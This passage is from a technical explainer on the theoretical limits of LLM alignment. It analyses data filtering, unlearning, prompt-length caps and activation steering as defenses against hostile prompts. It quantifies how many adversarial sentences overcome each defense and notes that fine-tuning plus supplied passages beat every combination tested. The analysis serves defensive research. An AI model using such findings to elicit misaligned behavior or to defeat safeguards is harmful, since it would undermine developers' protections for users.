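Ordinary fine-tuning isn't known to bring α to zero. Even in its ideal form, alignment training only multiplies a text's old probability by a positive factor, and the many-shot experiments suggest that real training mostly lowers the prior. A developer could lower α further by reducing the temperature τ, which gives the same rewards more weight. But the rewards usually come from an imperfect model of human preferences. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, the gap between training on such a reward and training on the true one grows exponentially with the reward's errors and with 1/τ.

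The developer also doesn't need to reduce a component's weight α to exactly zero. A model with a limited context that gives every string some probability gives every possible P₋ some positive weight, however small. For practical purposes, a component is gone once log 1/α exceeds all the evidence that fits into a prompt.

One way to check for this is to measure the model's total shortfall in predicting text from P₋, which is at most log 1/α. If the shortfall stays at 0.1 nats per token, log 1/α must be at least 100 for texts of 1,000 tokens and 10,000 for texts of 100,000. A per-token shortfall that shrinks as the text goes on would mean the model is still picking up the behavior.

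### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep a bad component from being learned at all, rather than train it away later. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes interest in this approach to the fragility of safety behavior learned in fine-tuning.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used a keyword list to choose which documents to remove, about 8% of the total. For one version, they also used a classifier in the last phase of training to avoid removing harmless documents. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the missing topics. They showed no clear loss in other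 abilities.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Theorem 1 concerns prompts, not fine-tuning, but the result is good evidence that the knowledge was missing, not just hidden.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods worked better in larger models.

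One reason to filter tokens is that unwanted text can appear in harmless documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, a few of which contained short passages of French, and that they could then prompt it to produce basic French. In BEB's terms, those passages left α small, but still large enough for a prompt to bring out French.

Filtering at full scale is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites high costs, classification errors and text that can be harmful in one context but harmless in another. Some current filters are also fairly broad. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing "not safe for work" content and personal data, but leaves filters for individual harms for later.

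### Knowing and doing

These experiments removed knowledge, whereas BEB's standard examples, such as rudeness and racism, are tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much less well on tendencies. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and a few examples in the prompt could still make them misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be toxic or attempt a harmful request without any precise knowledge.

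The mixture formula gives a more exact reason. Suppose a filtered model can only guess at 1,000 questions with four options each. The component that answers all of them correctly has a weight of 4⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so log 1/α is 1,386. Each correct answer in the prompt adds log 4 = 1.39 nats of evidence for this component but leaves the model guessing at the next question, so the attacker would have to supply every answer. An attacker trying to bring out rudeness would not have to supply every rude reply, because one can make the next more likely.

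An attacker who already has the facts can put them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the missing topics, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. This matters most for a model that can search for such passages itself, although they note that a person could often run the same search without the model.

A model might also learn from the prompt a *tendency* that was absent from its training data. Roger Dearnaley raises this possibility in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a 2023 essay that doesn't discuss the theorem. Filtering puts bad behavior outside the training distribution, but a model may still extrapolate to it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the related question of whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that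 passed the filter.

A behavior learned this way would not match the description of a model as a blend of its training sources. The theorem could still apply to it, because components don't have to come from the training data, as the earlier dice example showed. Deleting every hostile sentence from the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has no hostile component.

Filtering can also make refusals easier or harder to train. Earlier work found that models trained on less toxic text can be harder to align on toxic requests. But when Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it didn't refuse other questions notably more often. They suggest that the model only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That wouldn't help with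 insults, which mostly consist of familiar words.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove a capability from a trained model. One of them, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that its activations on the unwanted topic move toward a random vector. Rathi and Radford used it to suppress medical knowledge in their unfiltered models, then fine-tuned all the models on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed about a thirteenth as many tokens as the token-filtered model to catch up with the untreated one. The gap between the two methods grew with model size.

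O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful text. Unlike filtering, it kept models from using the answer even when the prompt included the passage containing it. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection across most attacks, including prompts with 16 worked examples. No combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage with the questions.

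Fast recovery suggests that the capability is still in the weights. But it doesn't measure α, because a model could be easy to retrain and still have no prompt that brings the behavior out.

### Limiting the length of the prompt

Wolf and colleagues point out that misaligning a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt, so a limit on prompt length could "in theory" act as a guardrail. The guarantee requires a prompt of about log(1/α)/β sentences, so a limit of L sentences removes the guarantee only if α is below e^(−βL).

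The table gives this threshold for several limits, assuming 20 tokens per sentence. The last two rows correspond to contexts of 128,000 and 1 million tokens, which existing models offer.

| Longest prompt (sentences) | α must be below, if β = 1 | α must be below, if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0025 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |
| 6,400 | 10⁻²⁷⁷⁹ | 10⁻¹³⁸⁹⁷ |
| 50,000 | 10⁻²¹⁷¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁵⁷³ |

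The rough estimates for Llama 2 put log 1/α between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. The pair most favorable to the developer, 30 and 5, gives a tipping point of six sentences. With the same β, a limit of 100 sentences would require log 1/α to be 500. Under the ideal form of alignment training, increasing log 1/α by the additional 470 nats would require a reward gap of at least 470τ, compared with 10τ in the earlier example.

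A five-sentence cap might suit a service that answers short questions, provided the cap applies to the whole conversation and not just each message. It would be impractical for a model that has to read contracts or work on a large program.

Even a model that meets the condition isn't proved safe, because the guaranteed lengths are only upper bounds, and shorter prompts may also work. To rule out an attack, the developer would need to know the largest amount of evidence any permitted prompt can carry. The extreme 40-word sentence imagined earlier carries 368 nats. A hundred like it carry 36,800, so a log 1/α of 500 would not protect against them. P₊ would also have to stay well behaved after every permitted prompt.

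### Steering the model while it answers

Theorem 1 assumes that the model's weights and internal processing stay the same while it answers. The original paper left steering aside as too new, but recommended that developers look into methods of this kind. Wolf, Wies and colleagues studied representation engineering, a form of activation steering that adds a vector at several layers of the model, in their 2024 follow-up, *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*.

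They score every answer +1 or −1. Let B₀ be the behavior expectation without steering and r the strength of the added vector. Their first theorem gives a lower bound on the expectation with steering:

B ≥ tanh(½Δλr + artanh B₀).

Here λ is how far the model's final representation moves per unit of steering strength, and Δ is the margin by which that movement separates good answers from bad ones. (The printed theorem omits the ½, but the proof includes it.) With scores of +1 and −1, artanh B₀ is half the log-odds of a good answer, so steering adds at least Δλr nats to those log-odds. Hostile sentences lower the same log-odds.

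A corollary turns this into a guarantee. With the ½ restored, the expectation exceeds 1 − ε if

r > (2/Δλ)(artanh(1 − ε) − artanh γ).

The paper states this for prompts that bring the unsteered expectation *below* γ, but the derivation works only if the expectation is γ or higher. As a prompt drives the unsteered expectation toward −1, artanh γ must therefore fall without limit and the required steering strength must grow without limit, so no single strength is enough for every prompt.

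### What steering costs

The second theorem concerns questions unrelated to the behavior. For these, the added vector acts like random noise on the scores of the possible answers. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p without steering, its probability with steering is, for most questions, at most

p / (p + (1 − p) · a · (1 + k²r²/2)),

where k measures the noise per unit of strength and a, which is at most about 0.5, measures how loose the bound is. For weak steering, the loss grows with r² while the gain in alignment grows with r, so a little steering can be a good bargain. With very strong steering, the model ends up guessing, and average accuracy on questions with N options falls to 1/N.

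The next table combines the two formulas. It uses the mixture from the running example, with α = e⁻²⁰ and 5 nats per hostile sentence, but assumes that P₋ always gives a bad answer and P₊ always gives a good one. The other values are Δλ = 2, k = 0.5, a = 0.5 and p = 90%.

| Hostile sentences in prompt | Strength needed for an expectation of +0.9 | Upper bound on correct answers to unrelated questions |
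|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 93% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 86% |
| 6 | 6.5 | 74% |
| 8 | 11.5 | 51% |
| 10 | 16.5 | 34% |

Each hostile sentence takes another 2.5 units of strength to cancel. If the developer fixes the strength at 2.5, the attacker needs just one more sentence. Steering at a fixed strength produces another frozen model with its own distribution over text, and Theorem 1 applies to that model if it contains a suitable component. To escape the theorem this way, the developer would have to raise the strength as prompts become more hostile. That would spare ordinary users the loss of accuracy only if the system can recognize a hostile prompt.

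### Measurements and limits

Wolf and colleagues steered the original Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers, and steered the chat version toward them. They made each set of steering vectors from 128 pairs of contrasting texts. A strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the behavior expectation, and it moderately lowered accuracy on four-option exam questions. With stronger steering, accuracy approached the 25% expected from guessing. Steering in either direction also made code generation worse, and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar trends.

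The curves had the predicted shape, but the theory predicted their steepness less well. The values of Δλ that fitted the behavior ranged from 0.5 to 3, while direct estimates from the representations ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. If the researchers fitted the formula as printed, without the ½, the true gap is twice as large.

The direct estimates also don't establish what the theorem requires, which is that the margin Δ holds between every good answer and every bad one after every prompt. Wolf and colleagues measured only the average separation for a handful of harmful requests. They also chose the "good" and "bad" tokens by comparing what the model tended to write with and without steering, which makes some separation almost inevitable. An appendix relaxes the assumption to allow some misclassified answers, but the guarantee then holds only up to a maximum steering strength.

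Very strong steering is a problem for the original guarantee as well. The proof assumes that the final representation keeps moving in proportion to r as r grows, but the experiments found this only for small values of r. Llama models rescale the final representation to a roughly fixed size before computing token scores, so the movement can't grow without limit. Very strong steering also broke the pattern in the persona experiments described earlier.

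The follow-up's own tests used plain requests without a long hostile prompt, though it cites earlier work in which representation engineering cut the success rate of adversarial attacks from 50% to less than 15%. To test the guarantee itself, someone would have to lengthen a hostile prompt sentence by sentence and measure how much extra steering it takes to cancel each added sentence.
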